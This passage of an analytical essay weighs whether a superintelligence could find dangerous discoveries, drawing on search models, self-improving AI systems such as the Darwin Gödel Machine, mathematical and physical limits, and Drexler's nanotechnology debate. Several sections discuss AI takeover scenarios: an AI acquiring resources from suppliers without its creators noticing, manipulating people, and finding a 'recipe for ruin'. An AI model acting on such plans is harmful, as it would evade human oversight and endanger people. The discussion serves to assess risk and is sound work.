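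Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* describes human intelligence as partly "taking advantage of the regularity of the search space". He cites a rough estimate that natural selection went through between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. Engineers have had far less time, but they have built wheeled vehicles that outrun cheetahs and skyscrapers taller than redwoods.

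Kruel had used flight to argue the opposite, since no aircraft was as manoeuvrable as a dragonfly or an eagle. His readers pointed out that large machines are at a disadvantage because weight increases faster than strength as things get bigger. Whether engineers or evolution did better depends on which abilities one compares. Still, engineers have outdone evolution often enough, and quickly enough, to make it hard to believe that intelligence searches no better than evolution. It is harder to say how much better than us a greater intelligence would search.

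Some readers argued that innovation increases with the number of scientists, their ability and the time they have to think, and that AI could greatly increase all three. Another reader replied that there are far more scientists now than in the nineteenth century, but they don't constantly come up with ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their finding is better evidence for Kruel's growing gaps than anything in his essays. But the number of transistors kept doubling, because companies kept hiring more researchers.

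### Research as repeated draws

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. The economist Samuel Kortum published a version of it in 1997 to explain why the number of researchers had risen sharply while the number of patents stayed roughly constant. In the model, research is like drawing tickets from a barrel. The number on each ticket is the quality of an idea, and an idea is worth using only if it is better than the best one so far.

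How often you can expect a draw to set a record doesn't depend on the numbers in the barrel. After 100 draws, each ticket is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the last one set a record is 1 in 100. For the thousandth ticket, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Adding up the chances for every draw gives about 5 records in the first 100 draws and about 12 in the first 100,000. So a searcher can estimate how often it will beat its own best result, even if it knows nothing about what it is searching.

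How large the improvements are depends on how common the very good tickets are. The table compares three possibilities:

- **Exponential:** the average ticket is worth 1, and tickets become about 2.7 times rarer with each extra unit of quality.
- **Pareto, with exponent 2:** every ticket is worth at least 1, and tickets become four times rarer each time the quality doubles.
- **Ceiling:** tickets are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and none is worth more than 10.

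| Kind of barrel | Average best of 100 draws | Average best of 100,000 draws | Chance of a ticket above 12 in 100 draws | Chance of a ticket above 12 in 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 5.2 | 12.1 | 0.06% | 46% |
| Pareto | 17.7 | 560 | 50% | Almost 100% |
| Ceiling | 9.90 | 9.9999 | 0 | 0 |

Making 1,000 times as many draws adds about 6.9 to the best result from the exponential barrel, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9. It multiplies the best result from the Pareto barrel by about 32, the square root of 1,000, and adds almost nothing to the best result from a barrel with a ceiling.

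Nobody can predict the next ticket from any of these barrels, so we can't use the unpredictability of a superintelligence's discoveries to identify which barrel it would draw from. The tickets already drawn help only a little, because the exponential and Pareto barrels differ most in how many extremely good tickets they contain, and a small sample contains few of those.

The last two columns concern a target, here any ticket worth more than 12. They show that diminishing returns are not always reassuring. With the exponential barrel, the extra draws raise the best result by only 6.9 units, but they raise the chance of hitting the target from about 1 in 1,600 to nearly 1 in 2. If a dangerous discovery is slightly beyond what people can reach, a system whose reach grows slowly may still find it. If no ticket is worth more than 10, no number of draws can hit the target.

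Kortum showed that drawing ideas from a Pareto distribution could account for steady growth in productivity if the amount of research kept growing exponentially. That fits the history of transistors fairly well. But the model describes technology as a whole, and the distribution for any particular target might be quite different. For example, if Gao is right about conventional superconductors at ordinary pressure, the highest temperature at which they can superconduct is well below room temperature.

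Yudkowsky uses similar mathematics to describe an "intelligence fizzle", a possibility he sets out but doesn't believe. Suppose an AI puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself and gains only log(*w*). If it starts with 1,000 units of work, it gains about 6.908. If it then adds that gain to its original effort, its return rises to about 6.915. Reinvesting again changes the return by less than a hundred-thousandth, so the improvement stops almost immediately.

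Yudkowsky argues that human evolution doesn't fit this pattern. Natural selection did not need ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains, even though it could not use those improved brains to choose the next mutation. An AI could use each improvement to look for the next one. This is a reasonable argument against the most pessimistic curve, though he admits that the rate of improvement is hard to quantify. It also applies only to the search for better minds, so it is weak evidence about the search for a particular material or machine.

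### Better draws instead of more

So far the model has treated intelligence as a way of drawing more tickets. A smarter system might also draw better tickets, and "better" could mean several things.

A superintelligence might be better at screening. If it can identify the best of every 1,000 candidates and test only that one, 100 tests will find as good a candidate as 100,000 tests would without screening. This could save years in a laboratory. But it is equivalent to making 1,000 times as many draws, so the best draw from the exponential barrel is still only 6.9 units higher, and the ceiling does not change.

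The gains are much larger if the system improves every idea it has. Suppose its ideas are ten times as good on average but still follow the exponential pattern. The best of 100 would then be worth about 52. A searcher would need about 2 × 10²² draws from the original distribution to match that.

A system might also switch to a different barrel. The chemist of 1850 who had to destroy a city with a few kilograms of metal was drawing from a barrel of chemical reactions, but uranium fission releases millions of times more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction. Physicists had to discover that atoms have nuclei before they could consider fission. This seems to be what Kruel meant by a conceptual revolution.

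The history of that change supports Kruel up to a point. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity by accident in 1896, when he found that uranium salts had darkened a photographic plate without being exposed to sunlight. But Silvanus Thompson noticed the same effect in London at about the same time. Many laboratories had uranium salts and photographic plates by then, so luck probably affected who made the discovery more than whether it was made. A superintelligence that ran many experiments would also depend less on any one lucky accident.

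The model does give some support to Kruel's argument about diversity, because more draws help only if they are different. A thousand copies of the same AI may have much the same ideas, and if they all draw the same ticket, 999 of the draws add nothing.

A system with one ultimate goal can still try many different things. A drug company's main goal is to make money, yet it pays separate teams to pursue competing approaches. An AI could similarly give its copies different assignments. Kruel finds it implausible that an AI with simple values would come up with new ideas just because doing so was useful. An experiment published in the same year as his 2011 essay is relevant because its program explored widely with no goal except being different.

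### Searching for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, worked with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. A program made slightly altered copies of the networks, tested them and chose which to copy again, in a process like selective breeding.

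In one version of the experiment, the program chose the robots that finished closest to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, it chose the robots that finished furthest from where other robots had finished. It kept an archive of earlier finishing places so that it would not keep going back to them. The goal did not affect its choices, and the search ended when a robot happened to reach it.

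Across 40 runs of each program in a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average, compared with 56,334 for the program that rewarded getting close. In a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness succeeded in only 3, about the same as choosing robots at random, which succeeded in 4.

The hard maze has dead ends near the goal, and the real route starts by leading away from the goal. Robots that went into a dead end scored well, so the program copied them and discarded the robots that had started on the right path. Lehman and Stanley call an objective like this deceptive. Under novelty search, a dead end no longer scored well after several robots had finished there.

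Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman call the intermediate results that lead to a solution stepping stones, and point out that these often don't resemble the solution. Their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* describes Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Stanley bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes became the car's wheels. Someone who had wanted a car from the start would probably have rejected the face.

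This result supports Kruel's point that useful discoveries can come from pursuing something else, but it counts against his view that they come from dumb luck. Random selection failed in 36 of the 40 runs. Novelty search did far better because it kept a record of where it had been and used it to go somewhere new.

Novelty search also depended on Lehman and Stanley's choice to compare robots by where they finished, which was a good measure of novelty in a maze. When they opened the outer wall so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search failed in almost all of 100 runs, because there were always new places to reach outside. In a very large space, a searcher has to know which kinds of novelty are worth pursuing.

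Those robots had tiny neural networks, and the programs altered them blindly. In newer systems, large language models suggest changes that draw on a great deal of human knowledge. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is an AI coding assistant that rewrites its own program. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, including some that scored poorly, and can go back to any of them. Its score on a test of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It did worse when the researchers made it build only on its latest version, which suggests that stepping stones still matter when the search is much better informed.

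In another 2025 example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which also uses language models to improve programs, looked for a way to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii added up to as much as possible. It raised the best known total from 2.634 to 2.635. Later that year, Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve found a very slightly larger total after trying only 150 programs. That search was impressively efficient, but the total cannot get much larger however clever the searcher is.

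Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, a 2026 system, does not use an archive. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists it as a minor example of AI helping to improve AI. A language model edits the code that trains a small neural network, and the system keeps the edit only if the result is better after five minutes of training. This works when small changes steadily improve the result, as they do for the farmer with the fertiliser, but it could easily get stuck where the doctor did. All four of these newer systems also rely on a score that a computer can work out quickly. Novelty search can put off the question of what counts as success, but somebody or something still has to recognise a solution when it appears.

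### Whether the returns could sustain an explosion

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published his paper in August 2026, when AI companies were using AI for a growing share of their research. He begins with a model that is quite close to Kruel's comparison between the light and the gap. The economist Charles Jones introduced an early version in 1995 and included two reasons why research gets harder. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, which Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect. They also use up the easier ideas, which he calls the fishing-out effect.

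Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of computers is fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The rate of improvement is then

dA/dt = kAʳ, where r = 1 + λ − β

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software and *k* is a constant. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, and lower if they get in each other's way. β is higher when ideas run out faster. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, because the extra researchers then more than make up for ideas running out.

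For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, then *r* is 1.3, and each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 2.5 times as fast. If β is 1.2 instead, *r* is 0.5, and each doubling makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. Efficiency then grows roughly with the square of time, which is too slow for an explosion, but the growth doesn't stop. So even if Kruel is right that the gaps grow faster than the light, AI could keep improving for a long time.

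In this model, AI gets more draws but not better ones. Ord points out that it therefore describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not really in intelligence. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself smarter.

When *r* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity on a particular date in the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and he mainly argues that even approaching infinity is harder than the equation suggests. Each improvement takes time to make and put into use before it can help with the next, and Ord calls this time the generation time. For *A* to become infinite by a certain date, the AI would need infinitely many improvements before then, so the generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero.

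The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, they can do the next doubling in one year because they now run twice as fast, and the one after that in six months. After four years, their speed would be infinite. But if no doubling could take less than three months, they would be 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and from then on their speed would grow exponentially, increasing 16-fold every year without ever becoming infinite.

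Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, and designing a better training process for a model takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself this way, without changing its underlying language models. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a fast exponential, and later level off.

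We may not be able to predict from measurements how far this would go. According to Ord, returns over a limited period cannot show whether growth will explode unless we already know the form of the equation, because slow progress can later speed up and fast progress can slow down. High and rising returns are some evidence for an explosion, but not proof.

The choice of scale is another problem. Ord notes that chess programs' ratings have improved roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. With Kruel's searchlight, too, the gap between discoveries might grow on one scale and stay the same on another, so saying that it is growing means little without specifying how to measure it.

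Ord warns that none of this makes AI research safe to automate. Even without an intelligence explosion, if AI made progress ten times as fast, a discovery that people would otherwise have made in 2046 could arrive within two years, leaving them a tenth of the time to prepare for it.

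## Physical, mathematical and practical limits on what can be found

Faster research brings a discovery forward only if the discovery is possible. If research is like drawing numbered tickets from a barrel, extra draws can never produce a number higher than the highest one in the barrel. Finding such limits seems to require knowing what is in a space that nobody has explored. Mathematicians can sometimes avoid this problem by proving something about every candidate at once, including the ones nobody has thought of.

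### Methods that do not exist

You can show that a calculation has a fast method by producing one, but to show that it has none, you have to rule out every possible method. Computer scientists call a proof that rules them out a lower bound, because it sets a minimum on the number of steps. Such proofs are hard to find. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) quotes Michael Sipser, who worked for years on the best-known problem of this sort and compared the work to going into the wilderness.

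On 23 November 2026, AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved an important lower bound known as VP ≠ VNP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with two formulas. If a square grid has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids follow the same pattern, and a 13 × 13 grid gives more than six billion products to add up.

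Gaussian elimination, a shortcut for the determinant, needs fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions for a 13 × 13 grid. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Herbert Ryser's 1963 method for the permanent takes about 100,000 multiplications for a 13 × 13 grid, which is still easy for a computer. For a 100 × 100 grid, it takes about 10³². A machine that did a billion billion multiplications a second would need about 4 million years.

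*The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (Orzel, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) could report only that researchers largely suspected a real difference between the two formulas, which the 2026 proofs then established. For any fixed power of the grid's size, such as n¹⁰ or n¹⁰⁰⁰, any method that uses only additions and multiplications will need more steps than that for some grids. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* notes that the two labs' proofs took partly different approaches, and that both labs wrote theirs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

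Before November, a superintelligence looking for a fast way to calculate permanents might have been in the position Kruel described, not knowing whether one existed. Now it could know that none exists, without listing the methods it might have tried. We know this too, so we can be sure there is at least one thing no superintelligence will discover, however unpredictable it is.

OpenAI has also settled how fast a computer can multiply two grids of numbers. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that in October OpenAI showed that, for grids with n rows and n columns, the work need grow only slightly faster than n to the power 2.25. In November it proved that no exact method using ordinary arithmetic can have a lower exponent. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method students learn.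 Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) dates the question of how fast grids can be multiplied to 1969.

A third result concerns quantum computers, which solve certain problems far faster than ordinary ones. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) describes a proof that exponential quantum speed-ups require a problem with some special structure. The proof measures speed by how often the computer has to look at its input. An AI system found it on its third day of work. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that the researcher who ran the project called the proof a negative result that lets others stop pursuing one approach.

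These limits are real but narrow. VP ≠ VNP is about exact answers, and Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda showed in 2001 that a computer can quickly estimate the permanent to any desired accuracy if the grid contains no negative numbers. VP ≠ VNP also describes how the work grows with the size of the grid, so it doesn't imply that any particular small grid is difficult.

The same is true of worst-case limits in general. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve every instance of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every town on a list and returns home. But in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that turned out to be the shortest. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) reports that by June researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units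 shorter than Helsgaun's, which was 855,597 units long. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. Helsgaun's route could have been used throughout the fourteen months before that proof was finished.

An AI with a practical aim would usually need only a plan that is good enough for the case it faces, so a theorem about the hardest cases may not apply. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would have expected from an efficient method for all NP problems.

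Many supposed limits are also only conjectures. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions about yes-or-no facts can all hold together. For years, researchers used the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a working assumption, which implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. According to Eurasia Review, OpenAI and Anthropic presented algorithms in October and November 2026 that refute the hypothesis. In June, Computational Complexity had still listed unbreakable codes among the things AI had not affected. By December, Zvi was reporting in *AI #197* on joint statements from US government agencies and large technology companies urging a rapid move to new kinds of encryption. Ruling out a discovery on mathematical grounds therefore requires checking whether the limit has been proved or only assumed.

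### How far ahead a superintelligence could see

Physics also limits what can be predicted. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that a mind with unlimited computing power, but still bound by the laws of physics, could not predict chaotic systems for long because small errors in them grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. They report that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than guesses based on the historical climate of the place.

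Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every day and starts at one thousandth of the size that would make the forecast useless. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts ten days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it to twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to thirty. Forecasting a year ahead would require a starting error of about one part in 10¹¹⁰. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Real weather doesn't follow this rule exactly, but in general the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, and a more intelligent forecaster would still need the measurements.

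Heninger and Johnson accept that some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 4 July ten years from now, but it will almost certainly be warmer there that month than in January. They also point out that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. If the same is true of the whole brain, a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a person will respond, which would make people harder to manipulate.

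One good objection from readers of the essay was that it conflates two claims, that a superintelligence would not be omniscient and that it would not be far more capable than us. An AI that did the work of trillions of clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would still be enormously more capable than we are, even though it could not forecast next year's weather.

Another objection was that people rarely deal with chaos by predicting it. They build roofs, so it matters much less when it will rain. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it, and con artists manipulate people without a model of each neuron. An intelligent agent would likewise choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable details.

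Chaos can help an agent that keeps intervening, because a small push has a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used small engine burns and passes by the Moon to redirect a spacecraft, ISEE-3, towards a comet it had not been built to visit. But they had to keep measuring its position and correcting its course. Similarly, an AI that lost contact with the people it was influencing would gradually lose control of the outcome.

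*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that the limits are real but finds no reason to think that humans are near them. Its best evidence comes from a forecasting contest about world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The contest scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.5. In the first year, the best participants scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the best had improved to 0.07. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, although most of them were not experts on the questions. If some people can do that much better than others by thinking carefully, it is probably possible to do better than the best people too.

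That room may be much smaller over decades. The paper quotes a thought experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. No amount of insight in 1870 could have revealed how those eggs would turn out. So the limits on prediction count against a plan that requires people and markets to do exactly as expected for thirty years, but not against one that the planner can revise every week.

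### Thinking without new data

Even in a world without chaos, a mind can learn only so much from the data it has. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses this to argue against an intelligence explosion. He describes an ideal reasoner that starts with some beliefs about which hypotheses are likely and updates them as data comes in. It could improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better beliefs or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect or faster than its hardware allows. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting beliefs, because by definition it held them before it learned anything. The remaining option is better data, which it can't get just by rewriting its own program.

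Extra tosses help far more than extra intelligence in working out whether a coin is biased. Suppose you know that a coin is either fair or comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, and you think the two are equally likely. If you toss it ten times and get six heads, the correct probability that it is biased is about 55 per cent, and a superintelligence that saw the same ten tosses would have to give the same answer. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favour of bias would be more than 500 million to one, and a schoolchild with a calculator could work that out.

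But scientists rarely extract everything their data contains. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, on data that biologists had been making public for decades. That data already contained the information needed for much better predictions, but people had failed to use it. Benthall uses his model to prove a limit on what anyone can get out of existing data, but the model doesn't show how close we are to that limit. He says the argument is not decisive. It also covers only what an AI could achieve by modifying itself. He makes no assumption about how hard it would be to gather more data, because that depends on the environment.

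*The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) similarly argues against "thinkism", Kelly's word for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the papers and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain the answer and the experiments take as long as cells take to grow. Simulations are faster than the real thing only because they leave something out, and somebody has to check that the omission doesn't matter. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

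The claim about physicists is too strong. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and the collider that confirmed it started work more than forty years later. Scientists also often accept a theory before the obvious test is possible. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Michael Nielsen* gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. Other Greeks objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year. Astronomers first measured this shift in 1838, long after they had accepted his theory.

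*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) considers when thinking is enough to make a discovery. Nielsen imagines having a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. You might work out that something like DNA was possible, but you would have to look to learn that human beings use it, because that depends on accidents of evolution. The same goes for the climate, psychology and much of medicine. But where people already have an accurate theory, they can discover new things by thinking alone. Public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers exchange secret messages, came from thinking about mathematics that was already known.

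Nielsen expects that many more such phenomena are hidden in our existing theories, and that a superintelligence would eventually find a lot of them. But he also cautions that physicists still cannot derive the equations for flowing water from the quantum theory of its molecules. The search for a room-temperature superconductor faces the same difficulty with the copper oxides, because physicists know the laws their atoms obey very well but cannot derive the materials' behavior from them.

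### Rome, Babylon and antimatter

Kruel made some of these points in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* in 2012. He asks whether a hundred of the world's best scientists and military strategists could defeat the Roman Empire if sent back in time. Even with a machine gun each, he says, they would run out of ammunition while the Romans adapted. They would know about smartphones but could not make one, because that takes a whole technological civilisation.

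The first reply began "Imagine a group of 530 Spaniards". Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly that many soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. Other readers objected that Rome had more soldiers, better technology and a sturdier society than the Aztecs. They also argued about whether the Spaniards could have done much with "a pocket knife and a volcano" (Cortés's men had climbed a volcano to collect sulphur for gunpowder). But Cortés won because of tens of thousands of local allies, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and a smallpox epidemic he had not planned, not by rebuilding Spanish industry in Mexico.

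The example partly supports Kruel. The visitors could not use most of what they knew, which is a good reason to doubt plans that need a new industry, but they also did not need most of that knowledge to win.

The time travellers in Rome would have found no steelworks or chip factories, while a superintelligence would be in a world full of them. Kruel answered that money is hard to use in secret, and that an AI couldn't build a company like Intel in a few years without its creators noticing. That seems right for a company the size of Intel, but it is less convincing for an order placed with an existing supplier.

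One reader thought that the AI could make up for a lack of time by thinking very fast, which might give it the equivalent of thousands of years to prepare a plan. Another replied that building things would take a century of work by other people, which fast thinking would barely shorten. As in the same disagreement about Kelly's experiments, how much fast thinking would help depends on the plan.

The Babylonian mathematician on a supercomputer has the opposite problem, with plenty of time to think but very little data. The mathematician might still get far in pure mathematics, which requires no measurements. Kruel then imagines all of Babylonian society running faster, and asks how many of its discoveries would still have to wait for experiments. He also asks whether a chimpanzee's brain would reach human intelligence if it ran a million times faster. If it wouldn't, he sees no reason why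 a human-level mind should reach a higher level by speeding up.

Vinge's example of the fast dog is almost the same, but he used it to show how far above us a different kind of mind could be. Both conclusions can be right. If speed cannot turn a chimpanzee into a person, speed alone may not turn a human-level AI into a superintelligence. But the comparison with chimpanzees also shows how much a better design matters, since human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees'.

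Kruel's last example is the antimatter bomb, which he offers as something possible that nobody can afford. Matter and antimatter destroy each other and release their whole mass as energy. He says that half a gram of antimatter would equal the Hiroshima bomb, and this is about right. Half a gram would destroy half a gram of ordinary matter as well, so the energy is

E = mc² = 0.001 kg × (3 × 10⁸ m/s)² = 9 × 10¹³ joules

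That is about 21 kilotons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15.

His other figure, that producing this much antimatter would take 2 billion years, depends on the equipment. Half a gram contains about 3 × 10²³ antiprotons, so he assumes a rate of about 5 million a second. Physicists built the existing machines to study antimatter. Someone who wanted to stockpile it could build more machines and design them differently, but even a thousandfold increase in the rate would leave the production time at 2 million years.

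Physics allows a much larger improvement than that. The minimum energy needed to make the antimatter is the same 9 × 10¹³ joules, or 25 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $2.5 million at ten cents each. Present methods waste nearly all the energy they use. The obstacle is therefore the lack of an efficient method, which a superintelligence might or might not find.

People have overcome practical limits of this kind before. In 1939 the physicist Niels Bohr thought that nobody could separate enough uranium for a bomb without turning the whole United States into a factory. The US government then spent about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people to build the bomb. Bohr was wrong to doubt that it would happen, but he was broadly right about the scale, and a project of that size is difficult to hide.

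### What cells and brains prove

Defenders of the inference often answer arguments about limits by pointing to something similar that already exists in nature. Such an example is the strongest kind of evidence that a target exists, but only for targets fairly similar to the example.

Birds prove that something heavier than air can fly. Engineers later built aircraft that could fly faster than sound or carry 400 passengers, but birds had not proved that either was possible. Kelly points out that aircraft with propellers and fixed wings use a form of flight unknown in nature. Engineers had to establish separately that it would work. They made little progress with some ideas that looked closer to the natural example, such as large aircraft with flapping wings.

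The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible in an object that weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, so intelligence of our kind doesn't need a power station. It doesn't prove that a much greater intelligence is possible, or that a computer could be as efficient. Kelly thinks that only something very like brain tissue would think very like a human. Heninger and Johnson add that chaos might make it extremely difficult to copy a brain in software. Neither point rules out a machine that is intelligent in some other way, and Kelly expects such machines to be useful because they will think differently.

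Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue using the example of algae. These machines can also transform a planet. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that something like "grey goo", the sometimes ridiculed idea of tiny machines that multiply out of control, has happened at least twice. The first was the origin of life. The second began about 2.4 billion years ago, when bacteria evolved to live on sunlight and give off oxygen, which was probably poisonous to much of the other life on Earth.

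### Drexler and Smalley on nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed going much further than cells do, with molecular assemblers that would build almost anything by holding reactive molecules in the right place until they bonded. He later published detailed calculations for machines made of stiff, diamond-like materials, which would work much faster than cells. Kruel's scenario uses this technology, so it matters how far the existence proof extends.

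Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that assemblers of this kind were impossible. He said a machine would have to control many atoms at once to control a chemical reaction, and there isn't room for that many mechanical fingers. He added that the fingers would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already position molecules without fingers.

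In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and can make wood and flesh but not steel or silicon crystals. Anyone who cites them as an example, he argued, has to accept the limits of their chemistry. Drexler responded that his machines would use a different chemistry, without water. The two did not reach agreement.

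Drexler and Smalley were each partly right. Smalley's general objection can't be correct, because ribosomes are machines that assemble molecules precisely. But once Drexler moved to dry machines made of hard materials, he could no longer use ribosomes as evidence and had to rely on his calculations. Living things do make some hard materials, including bone, the glassy shells of diatoms and the magnetic crystals inside certain bacteria, so biology provides a precedent for somewhat more than wood and flesh, but not for a factory made of diamond.

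In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient this kind of manufacturing might become, and it recommended experiments. Chemists have since made many small molecular machines, and biologists have used AI to design proteins that do not exist in nature. Much of this work is close to what cells already do, so it is better evidence for artificial biology than for Drexler's assemblers.

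A superintelligence might get from proteins to diamond assemblers in stages, using proteins to build slightly harder machines and then using those to build harder ones still. Each stage would need its own evidence. A catastrophe might not require the later stages, though, because things similar to living cells can already copy themselves and spread. Showing that diamond assemblers are impossible would therefore rule out one scenario but leave others that are closer to biology.

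### Nielsen's question about recipes for ruin

Nielsen asks a more general question, not tied to any particular technology. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple and inexpensive set of instructions that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. This question is about physics and existing human abilities. AI becomes relevant only afterwards, when one asks whether a superintelligence could find such a recipe.

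Asking what the oracle would answer is a good way to separate the issues, because even people who doubt that AI will have godlike powers can consider the question. Nielsen found that their intuitions differed enormously. Many people could not imagine that such a recipe was possible, while quite a few scientists with a broad knowledge of technology found it plausible.

One of Nielsen's examples is ice-nine, an imaginary form of ice from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It stays solid at room temperature and turns any water it touches into more ice-nine, so a single crystal freezes the oceans. Because this would need no large source of energy, he rejects the argument that great destruction always requires one. Some people reply that if ice-nine were possible, it would have formed by chance long ago.

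That is only partly reassuring, as a rough calculation shows. The oceans contain about 5 × 10⁴⁶ molecules of water. If each had taken up a new arrangement with its neighbours a trillion times a second for 4 billion years, there would have been about 10⁷⁶ arrangements. If a seed crystal needed 100 molecules, each facing in one particular direction out of ten, only one arrangement in 10¹⁰⁰ would be right, and the oceans would almost certainly have missed it. Real crystals form less randomly, so they would form more easily than this. But a designer who knew the structure wouldn't have to rely on chance.

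Nielsen's positive evidence is mostly historical. Fire would sound absurd to anyone who had never seen it, and so would a weapon that destroys a city when two pieces of metal come together. William Leahy, an American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. These examples show that matter can be dangerous in ways people don't expect. But neither fire nor the bomb was a recipe for ruin, because fire goes out when it runs out of fuel and the bomb required an enormous industry.

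The absence of recipes for ruin so far offers little reassurance, because if an earlier generation had found and used one, we might not be here. Nielsen doesn't claim to have a proof either way, and describes his belief that people will probably find such recipes one day as an opinion.

Nielsen also doubts that the answer is simply a fact about nature, because whether a discovery is catastrophic can depend on what people have discovered before it. A disease that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune, and a missile is less dangerous if somebody has already built a shield against it. He allows for exceptions that no defence could stop, such as a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible.

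Even if recipes for ruin exist, a superintelligence might not find them soon. Nielsen thinks the gap between what we know and a complete understanding of the universe is probably extremely large, and a system could speed up science a great deal while closing only a small part of that gap. Still, his intuition is that a near-future superintelligence would be perfectly capable of finding a recipe for ruin.

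## What AI systems found when set to look in 2025 and 2026

Nobody can yet test Nielsen's intuition on a superintelligence, but since 2025 people have used weaker AI systems to search for many things, including some that most experts thought did not exist. The results are useful evidence about searching if we count the failures too. News reports often give only the successes, but calculating a system's hit rate also requires the total number of attempts.

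### Shortcuts that experts thought did not exist

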